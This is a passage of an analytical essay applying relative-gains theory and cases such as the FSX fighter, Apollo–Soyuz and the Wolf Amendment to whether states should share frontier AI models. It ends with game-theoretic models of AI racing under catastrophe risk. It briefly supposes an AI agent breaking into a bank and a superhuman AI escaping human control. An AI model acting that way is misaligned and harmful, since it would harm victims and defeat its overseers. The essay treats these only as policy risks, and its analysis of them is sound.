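Japan paid heavily for what it learned. Conahan testified that the Air Force estimated the cost of an advanced F-16 at $26 million in 1985 dollars, or about $38 million in 1996 dollars. The F-2 was expected to cost $80 million each. Buying 130 F-16s would have cost about $5 billion, compared with some $14 billion for the whole F-2 programme. Part of the difference bought an aircraft better suited to attacking ships, but the difference also suggests that Japan's net gain was much smaller than talk of a giveaway implied.

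### Whether the feared competitor appeared

No Japanese company has become a rival to Boeing. Mitsubishi launched a regional airliner in 2008, but struggled for years to get it certified as safe for passengers and cancelled it in 2023 without delivering one. Designing a fighter teaches a company little about certifying an airliner, dealing with airline customers or providing repairs worldwide. Japanese firms have instead done well as Boeing's suppliers. GAO's *Japanese Aircraft Industry* counted 32 of them working on Boeing and Douglas airliners in 1992, and Mitsubishi now makes the composite wings of the Boeing 787.

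The evidence that the safeguards prevented a competitor from emerging is weak. Japan obtained most of the data and solved by itself the hardest problem on which the United States had withheld help. Lorell concluded in 1995 that American critics "grossly overestimated" the commercial value of defence technology to Japanese industry.

He expected the larger effect to be military, because Japan would join the few countries able to develop an advanced fighter. This came true slowly. Japan next bought an American aircraft, the F-35A (Defense Industry Daily, *Japan's Next F-X Fighters*). But in December 2022 it agreed to develop its next fighter with Britain and Italy, for service by 2035. The Diplomat (2022) called it extremely rare for Tokyo to choose a partner other than the United States for such a project. The Pentagon's worry about an independent Japanese industry was therefore better founded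 than the worry about airliners, though that independence took more than thirty years and Japan remains a close ally.

### Why an ally's fighter is an imperfect guide

The FSX dispute can't show that the United States gave much weight to relative gains. Much of what the Americans feared was that Boeing would sell fewer aircraft, which a government that gave relative gains no weight would also want to avoid. Without that commercial motive, the American reaction would seem to count against Powell's argument that the usability of force makes states act as if they minded a partner's gain. Nobody in Washington expected Japan to use the FSX against the United States, so if Powell is right, the Americans should have cared very little about Japan's gain, but they cared a great deal.

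The dispute suggests that the weight on relative gains was well below 1, since even the critics mostly asked for better terms. The alliance made those terms easier to get. Japan relied on American protection and let American engineers work inside the project, whereas China would be unlikely to accept either arrangement in return for an AI model.

Washington could also share only part of the F-16's technology. It released most of the documents, withheld the rest, and sold engines without explaining how to make their most advanced parts. Model weights are harder to share in part, because a leading state has no reliable way to remove a dangerous skill and be sure the recipient can't restore it.

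## Space cooperation between rivals from Apollo–Soyuz to the Wolf Amendment

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews shook hands in the passage between them. Unlike Japan, which was an American ally during the FSX dispute, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons that it might one day use against the United States. The two governments could still fly together because their engineers found a way to join the spacecraft while revealing little about how either one worked. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell 1978), NASA's official history of the project, describes how they did it. The book gives mainly the American side because Soviet officials told the two historians that they did not wish to discuss history.

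### A docking port that either side could build

Until then both countries had docked spacecraft by pushing a probe on one craft into a cone on the other. The two sides first considered linking a Soviet craft to Skylab, an American space station, but with probes and cones they would have had to redesign their spacecraft to fit each other. The Soviets feared this would mean handing over sensitive details of their systems without getting the same in return, according to *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* (Jenks, 2021).

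They agreed instead that each craft would carry a ring with guides around its edge. When the craft touch, the guides on one ring slide between those on the other and align them. Small latches catch, shock absorbers soften the impact, and an electric winch pulls the craft together until stronger latches lock them into an airtight joint. Either craft can do the catching while the other holds still, so the engineers called the design androgynous. Only the parts that touch have to match, so each side can design everything behind them differently.

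When the two teams compared docking plans in Moscow in late 1971, the Americans wanted four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. Hydraulic absorbers usually fail by leaking, and with eight, the others could compensate if one leaked. The Soviets preferred three guides and six electromechanical absorbers, which are more likely to jam, so having fewer was safer. Ezell and Ezell recount that the teams settled on three guides, partly because the Soviets had already put more work into their version. They used the American design for the small latches and the Soviet design for the large ones. They didn't need to agree on shock absorbers, so each side built the type it preferred.

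Ezell and Ezell report that NASA's George Low had already suggested using Apollo and Soyuz instead of designing a link for future spacecraft. Using existing craft meant that neither country had to reveal much about its next generation. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen and Soyuz's held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, so the Americans built a small airlock to fit between the craft. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report* describes this docking module as new and the modifications to both spacecraft as minor.

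Even a simple interface required a lot of discussion. Caldwell Johnson, the American docking designer, concluded that the key designers had to meet often and make decisions on the spot. He thought dividing the parts between the two countries would take just as long as designing them together. NASA also needed to know about earlier Soviet failures before it could trust a Soyuz with its astronauts' lives.

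Moscow tried to control what these meetings revealed. *Handshakes and histories*, in The Space Review, describes a Soviet order of December 1972 to set up a separate control centre that Americans could visit. Officials had to keep military work away from it and take the engineers who met Americans off military projects, and the KGB checked that they did. The project's Soviet director, Konstantin Bushuyev, was a senior spacecraft designer, but the Americans knew him only as a professor.

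### The fear of a giveaway

By June 1971, reporters were asking whether NASA would "give away" American know-how. Ezell and Ezell record that Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre in Houston, replied that the two sides only had to agree on the docking equipment. In 1975, a few weeks before the Apollo–Soyuz launch, a CIA official told Senator William Proxmire's subcommittee that neither country would gain much technically, since so much about Apollo was already public. The official said the Soviets would benefit mainly from seeing how Americans trained. Proxmire still opposed the flight, partly on safety grounds and partly because he thought there was "more to be gained by the Soviets".

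Christopher Kraft, Gilruth's successor, later called the charges of a technology giveaway unfounded. He wrote that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory. NASA did lend the Soviets an Apollo radio, but the Americans were already replacing that model, and Soviet factories could not have made its components. Kraft thought the Soviets might have learned something about how NASA managed large projects, but he doubted they could apply it to their own system.

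Kraft was defending his own project, so his word alone would not settle the matter. The CIA, which had less reason to make NASA look good, had reached much the same conclusion before the flight. But neither could see what Soviet engineers later did with what they had learned, and management knowledge spreads without leaving evidence.

Kraft said NASA also learned a good deal about the Soviet programme that it would otherwise have missed. According to The Space Review, soon after a museum in Washington put a mockup of the joined spacecraft on display, American intelligence officers came one evening to measure the Soyuz. Apollo–Soyuz also kept NASA's flight team working during the long gap before the Space Shuttle.

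In Snidal's terms, the American gain, V, was modest, but the docking ring kept the Soviet gain, W, small. A government could therefore weigh W quite heavily and still accept the deal. However, the mission presented the two countries as equals, although Apollo had reached the Moon and Soyuz had not. Some of Proxmire's colleagues might reasonably have counted that as a Soviet gain in prestige, which the docking ring could not prevent, even if no technology had changed hands.

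Apollo–Soyuz is weak evidence about whether rivals will share something valuable, because the engineers designed it to avoid such sharing. It also did not lead to lasting cooperation. The two sides discussed a second flight and a docking between the Shuttle and a Soviet station, but Washington lost interest in détente after the Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola, and relations became much worse when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

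Technology transfer was still a major concern a decade after the Apollo–Soyuz flight, according to *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The study accepted the need for precautions but warned that overly strict controls could block useful scientific exchange. They could also isolate the United States, since other Western countries were already working with the Soviets in space.

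### Cooperation with a weakened Russia

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia's economy shrank by roughly two fifths over the next decade. American shuttles docked nine times with Mir, the Russian space station, between 1995 and 1998, and NASA paid Russia about $400 million for its part in the programme. NASA notes that the shuttles used androgynous docking units built in Russia, so the United States ended up buying this technology from its former rival.

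Russia also joined the project that became the International Space Station, after a 1993 bargain that limited its sales of rocket-engine technology to India. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) attributed the change to a broad improvement in political relations between the United States and Russia, and said such programmes "would have been unimaginable just a few years ago".

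Powell's theory predicts this. A Russia that struggled to pay its soldiers was unlikely to attack the United States, so a gain for Russia did little to threaten American security. Washington even had a reason to want Russia to gain, because employing unpaid Russian rocket engineers in a joint project could make America safer if they might otherwise have gone to work for Iran or North Korea. In that case the weight on Russia's gain would have been negative, outside the range Snidal considered.

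The United States and Russia shared far more on the International Space Station than the Americans and Soviets had in 1975. Russian engines helped keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supplied power to the Russian modules. Each side therefore had something to lose by leaving, which Keohane would have expected to help the arrangement last. But it also created the kind of dependence Waltz warned about. After the United States retired the Shuttle in 2011, Russian capsules were the only way to send astronauts to the station until 2020, and NASA kept buying seats on them even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The partnership continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, mainly because neither side could easily run the station alone.

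A government that shares because its rival is weak also has to consider what happens if the rival recovers. The United States could not take back what Russian engineers had learned, even once it had its own capsules and could stop buying seats on Soyuz.

### Failed rockets and tighter satellite controls

In the 1990s American companies paid China to launch their satellites on its Long March rockets. A satellite and its rocket are almost as separate as the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft were, so the companies could bolt a sealed satellite to a Chinese rocket without explaining how the satellite worked. The United States sent guards to make sure no one looked inside.

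This separation was harder to maintain after an accident. A Chinese rocket carrying a Hughes satellite exploded in January 1995, and another carrying a Loral satellite crashed seconds after launch in February 1996. Insurers would not cover another flight until they knew the causes. Hughes engineers helped investigate the first failure. A review led by Loral questioned the Chinese explanation of the second and pointed to a different part of the guidance system. The companies wanted reliable launches for their customers, but missiles also need guidance systems.

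A House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox examined these cases along with allegations of Chinese nuclear spying. Its report, released in redacted form in May 1999, concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China information that made its rockets more reliable and could also help its missiles. Scholars at Stanford University soon challenged parts of the Cox Report as inaccurate or exaggerated. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. The settlements were over breaches of export rules and did not establish how much Chinese missiles had improved.

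Congress had acted before the report appeared, passing a law in October 1998 that moved commercial communications satellites back onto the munitions list. Exports to any country, including allies, then needed State Department approval. European manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and China launched some of these satellites from 2005 onwards. American companies lost sales, though analysts disagree about how many of those losses the controls caused. In 2013 Congress allowed looser rules for most countries but kept the ban on satellite exports to China.

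The controls probably made it harder for China to learn from American engineers. But by applying them to everyone, the United States reduced its own gain from trade with countries it had no reason to fear, and gave European companies a chance to supply China instead.

### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011. It is a condition on the agency's funding, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* lists the version passed in January 2026 as section 526 of that year's appropriations act.

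Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) reproduces the current text of the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from using its funds for any policy, programme, order or contract "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or a Chinese-owned company. The amendment also bars NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. The 2011 version applied to the White House science office as well, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*.

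The amendment has two exceptions, although people sometimes describe it as a total ban. An activity can go ahead if Congress authorises it in a later law, or if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it carries no risk of giving China technology or information with implications for national or economic security. NASA must also certify that nobody involved will knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found directly responsible for human-rights violations. The Space Review quotes the rule that NASA must notify the FBI and the appropriations committees at least 30 days beforehand, with details such as the agenda and main participants.

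The Wolf Amendment restricts bilateral work with China even if no money changes hands, but activities with additional countries are generally permitted, according to Caltech's guidance for its researchers, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China* adds that Chinese nationals may work on NASA-funded projects if they have no current affiliation with a Chinese university. In 2013 NASA officials misread the rule and turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets around other stars, then reversed the decision after Wolf objected that his amendment did not cover such an event.

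The handling of China's lunar samples shows how the second exception works. In December 2020 the Chang'e 5 mission brought back about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil from a younger region of the Moon than the Apollo astronauts had visited. In late 2023 NASA told Congress it intended to let NASA-funded researchers apply for samples. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, an internal NASA email called this "necessary" because of the samples' "unique value". NASA had used the exception for these samples but kept the general ban, so the newspaper was only partly right to complain that the amendment still prevented collaboration with the Chinese institutions holding them. In April 2025 China announced that Brown and Stony Brook universities were among seven foreign institutions that would borrow samples.

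American scientists can learn from a Moon rock without helping China build better rockets, so studying one is the easiest kind of case for the exception. NASA has also exchanged data with China to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars, which also reveals little about either side's technology.

### Whether exclusion kept the United States ahead

In 1992, nineteen years before the Wolf Amendment, China approved the plan that led to its own space station. It launched its first small space laboratory in September 2011, months after Congress passed the amendment, so construction must have begun years earlier. China finished assembling its present station in 2022. It has also landed spacecraft on the far side of the Moon and brought back samples from there, and it plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

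Critics often cite these achievements as evidence that exclusion failed, an argument New Space Economy summarises. The achievements show that China could build a station without NASA's help, but not how quickly it would have advanced with it. If access to NASA would have saved Chinese engineers two years on a docking system or a life-support unit, the amendment preserved two years of American advantage, even though China eventually built both.

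Two other possibilities make the amendment look less useful. China could buy knowledge elsewhere, as it had when it bought Soyuz technology from Russia in the 1990s. Joining the International Space Station might also have given China less reason to build a complete station of its own. Europe and Japan joined and have never developed their own spacecraft for carrying astronauts. The comparison is weak because neither wanted independence as badly as China did, but American refusals had also encouraged Japan to design more of the FSX fighter itself. Including China could have left the United States further ahead if it had made China dependent on NASA.

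Supporters of the amendment argue that Chinese space research is closely connected with the country's armed forces. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found NASA-supported collaborations involving several institutions linked to China's defence industry. When the committee announced the report, its chairman, John Moolenaar, said he wanted to protect "the taxpayer-funded research that keeps America ahead". His argument combines concern about relative gains with military fears. The amendment's text also combines the two by mentioning both economic and national security, though its human-rights condition is unrelated to either.

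The same committee report makes the amendment harder to evaluate. If prohibited collaborations continued for years, supporters can argue that better enforcement would have achieved more, while opponents can argue that a rule NASA cannot enforce will mostly burden honest researchers. Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), an opinion piece, calls for a stronger law, but the debate Payload reported included the case for repeal. PolicySoup's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025) describes a bill, listed as still in committee, that would put similar restrictions into a standalone law and extend them to the White House science office and the National Space Council.

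The United States does keep a large lead in some areas, the most important being launch, but the amendment had little to do with that one. In 2024 the United States launched more than twice as many rockets into orbit as China, mostly because SpaceX had learned to land and reuse its boosters. Export controls protect that technology from China whether or not NASA holds joint meetings with Chinese scientists. The amendment probably kept a modest amount of know-how from China and did some harm to American science, and there is no good evidence that it decided which country led.

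### Why a model is harder to share than a docking port

The docking ring let the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft join without giving either side the other's engines or computers. A copy of a model's weights contains the capability itself, so Kraft's reassurance about factory visits doesn't apply to sharing weights. His argument fits training methods a little better, since an engineer who reads about a method still needs practice to make it work.

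Selling access to a model over the internet looks more like sharing a docking port, except that a customer can use the answers to train a competing model, whereas docking with Apollo repeatedly would not have taught the Soviets to build its engines. A supplier can limit this distillation by restricting the number of questions each customer asks and watching for suspicious patterns, though that also makes the service less useful.

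Rival states could still agree on standards that serve as interfaces between their AI systems. For example, they could use the same format for reporting accidents, or run the same safety tests on their own models and exchange only the results. They could also agree on how an AI agent should identify itself when it contacts a computer in the other country. The United States and China could arrange this through their new channel for AI incidents.

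The Long March failures suggest that investigating accidents would strain such an arrangement. Reporting that an AI agent has broken into a bank reveals little about the model behind it, but explaining why it did so may require sharing logs and details of its training. Rivals would have to decide beforehand what each must disclose, because after an accident both will be under pressure and suspicious of each other.

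This kind of cooperation also lacks most of the benefits that make sharing capabilities attractive. A shared accident report can prevent harm, but it won't help the follower's scientists discover a drug that the leader's patients can use. The leader can accept such cooperation because it adds so little to the follower's military or commercial strength. For the same reason, a follower that wants the leader's best model will not see such cooperation as a substitute.

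## How the number of powers changes the calculation

American satellite controls achieved less against China because European manufacturers were free to work with China. A calculation with only two states leaves out such third parties. Snidal found that concern about relative gains matters much less when more than two states compete, and concluded that it could not support the realist critique of cooperation.

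### Dividing the concern among more rivals

With two states, a government that gives weight r to its relative position subtracts r for each unit its partner gains. With n states, it has n − 1 others to compare itself with. Suppose it compares itself with their average. If one of them makes a deal with it and gains W while the rest gain nothing, the average gain of the others is W/(n − 1). The government's utility is then

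U = V − rW/(n − 1)

where V is its own gain. The partner's gain counts for half as much with three states as with two, and for a third as much with four. The table applies this to the earlier transfer of model weights, worth 4 to the leader and 10 to the follower.

| Number of states | Share of the concern that falls on the partner | Leader's payoff at r = 1 | Leader's payoff at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
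| 2 | 1 | −6 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 11 | 1/10 | 3 | 3.5 |

The leader accepts if n − 1, the number of other states, is greater than rW/V. At r = 1 that ratio is 2.5, so even a leader that cares only about its rank accepts if there are at least three other states.

Extra states also make cooperation easier in the games from the two-state case. With two states, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when r exceeds one third. With one bystander, r must exceed two thirds, and with two bystanders the change never happens. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two states that care only about rank cannot cooperate if they discount the future at all. Adding two bystanders allows them to cooperate if the next round counts for at least 71 percent as much as the present one.

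All of this depends on averaging across rivals, which is reasonable if a government doesn't know which of them it will one day have to fight. If three are equally likely, there is only a one in three chance that the rival it shared with will be its future enemy. But a government might count each rival's gain in full, as if it could end up fighting any or all of them. The presence of bystanders would then not reduce the leader's loss from sharing, and its payoff would stay at −6 in every row of the table.

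### What a state loses by staying out

In Snidal's argument, states also have a more competitive reason to cooperate. When there are many states, those that stay out of a deal fall behind those that join.

Suppose there are three states, all with an r of 1, and the third can supply a model as good as the leader's. If the leader refuses to share, the third state makes the same deal with the follower. The third state then gains 4 and the follower gains 10, an average of 7, so the leader's payoff is −7. If the leader makes the deal itself and the follower no longer needs the other supplier, the leader's payoff is −1. The leader would prefer that nobody shared, but it can't stop the third state from sharing, and it loses far less by making the deal itself.

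This works only if another state has something equally good and is willing to share it. Russia was such a state when it sold Soyuz technology to China in the 1990s.

The pressure can also draw every state into deals that improve nobody's rank. If they all share with one another and gain equally, governments that care only about rank are no better off, although their citizens still get the new medicines and cheaper goods.

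Having more powers can also discourage sharing, because alliances become less dependable. During the Cold War, the United States could strengthen West Germany without much fear that it would change sides. When several states are about equally strong, an ally can turn to another protector, so a government that shares a capability with it may be helping a future opponent.

### When one rival matters more than the rest

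Grieco objected that states do not weigh all their rivals equally. Suppose the follower accounts for 0.9 of the leader's concern and all other states together account for 0.1. At r = 1, the leader's payoff from the transfer is 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5, however many other states there are. The leader would agree to the transfer only if the follower's share of its concern fell below 0.4.

The 1993 exchange among Grieco, Powell and Snidal did not resolve this objection. Snidal offered another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. But the number of states does not appear in the calculation that gives −5, so adding states can help only if it reduces the follower's share of the concern, which depends on who the new states are. Powell's model, which he defended and Grieco thought constructive but incomplete, suggests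 a way to estimate the shares, since a rival that might plausibly attack should account for far more of the concern than one that would not.

Unequal power can also make a state more willing to help a rival. In the 1980s the United States agreed to fit American electronics to Chinese fighter aircraft, because both countries feared the Soviet Union more than each other. (Washington suspended the work after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989.) A stronger China was useful to the Americans as long as they faced a more dangerous power. In AI the United States has no stronger power to worry about, so it lacks that reason to share with China. Countries behind the leader might have a similar reason to share with one another.

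Snidal accepted that when a few states are far more important than the rest, relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom.

Mearsheimer (1994), a realist, claimed the result for realism in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, calling Powell's and Snidal's arguments "essentially realist" (quoted in the lecture notes *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*). That description is fair, because the number of powers and the usefulness of force are both standard realist concerns, and neither argument depends on institutions. Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, called relative gains a "muddled question" and defended the importance of institutions. If Snidal is right, the effect he described would require other states to become serious competitors in AI, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not produce it.

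### Percentages and broken-up states

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that Snidal's conclusion rests on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. He wrote that states compare gains in percentages, whereas the usual analysis compares absolute amounts, and that the number of states now grows because existing ones break up, as the Soviet Union did. When both assumptions are corrected, concern about relative gains can still obstruct cooperation under many conditions, even as the number of states rises.

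Suppose the leader's capabilities stand at 100 and the follower's at 60, and sharing a model would add 4 to the leader's and 10 to the follower's. The leader gains 4 percent and the follower 16.7 percent. If the leader cares only about its rank, its payoff is its own percentage gain minus the follower's, or −12.7 percentage points. Now suppose the follower splits into two states of 30 each, and only one gets the model. That state gains 10, or 33.3 percent, and the other gains nothing. Their average gain is still 16.7 percent, so the leader's payoff doesn't change. If the deal with this smaller state were half the size, the payoff would be −6.3 points, and the leader would still refuse.

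The point about break-ups has little bearing on AI, because a new AI power would emerge by learning to build frontier models, which would leave the existing powers as large as before. The point about percentages is more important. It makes sense between large powers, because the likely outcome of a war depends more on the ratio of the two forces than on the difference between them. But taken alone, it implies that a leader should be most afraid of helping the weakest countries, since a state with capabilities of 5 would triple its strength by gaining 10. Few people in Washington would worry if Luxembourg's power tripled. Percentages therefore seem useful only when combined with Grieco's point that some rivals matter much more than others.

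### How many AI powers there are

As of 2026, the United States and China appear to be the only states that can build frontier models. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the strongest models were American, and the open-weight models a few months behind them were Chinese. Those tests measure one kind of skill, and the institute did not try to survey every developer. But training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and many well-known researchers, so a third country would find it hard to train one in secret.

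Some other countries come close in some respects. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. France's Mistral trains its own models, but they have generally trailed the best American models by more than the leading Chinese ones have. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do a lot to stop other countries from building frontier models, but neither has built one.

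The number of competitors is larger if we count companies instead of states. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers whose systems concerned it. A domestic competitor may well be a more pressing threat to a company than a foreign one. But Washington has no reason to treat the seven Chinese developers as separate rivals, because they all answer to the same government, which could pass a model shared with one of them to the others.

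With two builders, n is 2, so Snidal's division has no effect. This may also explain why a forecast by Liberman was too optimistic about chips. He argued in 1996 that security-based concerns about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because power would be spread among several states. The United States has since restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Liberman's reasoning may still be sound, because it assumed several powers and AI has only two.

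A third AI power might change less than the table suggests. If France caught up with the frontier, there would be three AI powers, but the United States would not expect a French attack, so China's share of its concern would hardly change. If Russia caught up, US concern might be split more evenly. With weights of 0.6 on China and 0.4 on Russia, the United States' payoff from sharing with China at r = 1 would be −2, which is better than −5 but still low enough that it would refuse to share.

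### The case for a multipolar contest

In the opinion piece *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong argue that the AI world is becoming more multipolar, like the rest of international politics, and reject the picture of two players. They point to Saudi Arabia, which has plenty of energy and wants to become the third-largest AI market, and to companies in France and Israel that pledge to lead in specialised applications. They expect India to become a main supplier of engineers. They also argue that medium-sized powers can gain bargaining strength by forming unusual alignments.

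None of these examples is a frontier model. Saudi Arabia's large market gives it influence over suppliers, as a big airline has over Boeing, but doesn't make it a state whose AI Washington must match. Middle powers can still affect the leader's calculation in other ways. Data centres in the Gulf would provide the inference compute to run a model that someone else had trained. A group of European governments could pool their money and chips to build one frontier model. Mosher's theory covers mergers of this kind, with the European Union as his example. Washington would not fear such a Europe much, but Europe might sell China what the United States had refused, as European satellite makers did, and American refusals would then achieve less.

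Babic and Wong also compare global AI competition to a stag hunt, because a developer can exclude people from using its model, while one person's use takes little from anyone else. But which game the states are playing depends on how each values its own and its rival's results, and these properties don't settle that. When there are bystanders, though, states can care more about rank before the game stops being a stag hunt. So if Babic and Wong are right that there are many players, the stag hunt they hope for is more likely to last.

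For now, the argument that a state falls behind by refusing to share applies most strongly to third countries. If the United States refuses to share with India or Saudi Arabia, they can turn to Chinese models, whose weights are often free to download, and the United States loses customers and influence. Sharing with a middle power also does little to weaken the leader's relative position. If an ally accounts for 0.1 of the leader's concern about relative gains, a transfer that gives the leader 4 and the ally 10 is worth 4 − (0.1 × 10) = 3 to the leader, even at r = 1. A leader that would refuse to share with China on almost any terms might therefore compete with China to supply everyone else.

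### Copies that reach third parties

Model weights may not stay with the state that receives them. Spies or criminals can steal them, or the recipient can pass them to a friendly government. A company can also train its own model on the shared one and publish the result.

If m other states end up with the model and each gains W, the leader's utility becomes

U = V − rmW/(n − 1)

Because a model is non-rival, every other state could obtain a full copy. In that case m equals n − 1, the two cancel out, and the leader's payoff at r = 1 is −6, as it was with two states. A complete leak therefore removes the whole benefit of having more states in the comparison, and even a modest risk of one can stop a deal. With four states, sharing is worth about 0.7 to the leader if the copy stays where it is and −6 if everyone obtains it, so a one-in-ten chance of a complete leak cancels the gain.

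These figures somewhat overstate the harm from leaks, because a country with few chips would gain much less than 10 from a copy. They also leave out the follower's wish to keep an advantage. At r = 1 and with four states, the follower's payoff is about 8.7 if it alone gets the model but only 2 if the other two states also get it. A follower that cares about rank therefore has good reason to guard its copy, which gives some protection against deliberate resale but not against theft. However, Chinese companies that publish their weights evidently expect to gain more from publishing than from secrecy.

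If the United States shared a model with China, a leak from China to other countries would add little to an already large loss. When China accounts for 0.9 of US concern about relative gains, even a complete leak lowers the US payoff only from −5 to −6. A leak from an ally to China would do much more damage. Sharing with the ally is worth 3 to the United States, but if China also obtains the model and gains 10, the payoff falls to −6. The United States should therefore refuse its ally if the chance of such a leak exceeds one in three.

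Toshiba's illegal sales of machine tools to the Soviet Union show that technology can leak through an ally, and model weights are much easier to move. Each additional government that holds a copy of the weights also gives Chinese spies another target, and some governments will protect their copies badly. Washington can avoid most of this risk by selling its allies access over the internet instead, though an ally may not want its armed forces to depend on a service that Washington can switch off.

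## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes sharing more acceptable

A leaked model reduces the leader's advantage over its rivals, but a sufficiently dangerous model could do every state far more harm. Many AI researchers worry that a system more capable than people could escape human control, or that a small group could use one to do enormous harm. They also think this is more likely when developers race each other, because racing developers spend less time on safety. Such a disaster would destroy the leader along with the follower, making the lead worthless. A leader might therefore accept a smaller lead if sharing its AI ended the race and made the disaster less likely.

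### How much risk would persuade a leader to share

Suppose the leader values keeping its lead at 10, parity with the follower at 6 and a catastrophe at 0. If racing carries a risk p of catastrophe, racing is worth 10(1 − p) to the leader. If sharing brings parity and leaves a risk q, sharing is worth 6(1 − q). The leader does better by sharing if

p > 1 − 0.6(1 − q)

If sharing cuts the risk to 5 percent, the leader shares only when racing carries a risk above 43 percent. If sharing leaves the risk at 20 percent, the threshold is 52 percent. Even if sharing removed the risk, the leader would still race when racing carried a risk below 40 percent, because sharing would mean giving up 40 percent of its payoff for certain.

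Most published estimates of the danger are lower than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk from racing at 15 percent, based partly on a survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At 15 percent, racing is worth 8.5 to this leader, and sharing is worth at most 6.

The answer changes if the leader thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing its lead. Suppose it values the lead at 60 and parity at 56, with catastrophe still at 0. Parity is worth 4 less than the lead, as before, but the thresholds fall to 11 and 25 percent. When racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader now shares if doing so cuts that risk to 5 percent. As catastrophe gets worse relative to losing the lead, the decision depends less on the lead and more on whether sharing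 reduces the risk at all.

Concern about relative gains raises the threshold again. Going back to the first set of values, suppose the follower gets 2 if the leader keeps its lead, 6 at parity and 0 in a catastrophe. A leader with a relative-gains weight of 0.5 subtracts half of the follower's payoff from its own, so the lead is worth 9 to it and parity only 3. It shares only if the risk of catastrophe from racing is above 68 percent. At a weight of 1, parity is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe, so the leader never shares. Probably no government gives relative gains that much weight, but fear of a shared catastrophe can persuade a state to share only if it cares about its own survival as well as its rank.

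The leader in this example is also certain to keep its lead if it races. If it had only an 80 percent chance of doing so, and the follower's victory were worth 2 to the leader, the first threshold would fall from 43 to 32 percent.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Several recent papers model how states or companies choose between racing and pausing. In these models, neither side can give its AI to the other, so they don't directly address when the leading side should share, but they do show when fear of catastrophe changes what rivals do.

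In the most pessimistic of these models, it changes nothing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two equally capable states that are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize, and if one state waits, the other deploys. The payoffs are

Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

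Wait: −(1 − π)D

where V is the prize, π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the harm a catastrophe does to each state and I is the cost of deploying. The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the chance of safety is 80 percent, the prize is 20, the cost is 8 and the harm is 100. Deploying first is worth −12 and waiting is worth −20, so each state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if none did. If the harm is 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −192 and −200, and deploying is still better by 8.

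Tan calls the range of prizes for which states behave this way the "suicide region". With these figures, it runs from 10 to 35 when the harm is 100, and from 10 to 260 when the harm is 1,000. (Tan's proof that the region grows with the harm subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) A limited disaster that frightened both governments would therefore not stop the race by itself, because it would raise their estimate of D without making waiting safer.

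Fear can speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a state expects its own AI to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it expects deploying first to lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium". The premium grows from 10 to 100 when the harm from a catastrophe grows from 100 to 1,000, so the governments that fear AI most may also be the quickest to deploy it.

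One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example, promising the loser about 42 percent would stop either state from deploying until the prize reached 60, the point at which the two states together would gain from deployment. If they split the prize equally, neither would have any reason to be first. The two states in Tan's model race even though they are evenly matched, so a leader would not stop the race by giving its rival a copy of its AI to help it catch up. To stop it, the leader would have to share what the AI later produced.

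### When both states would rather pause

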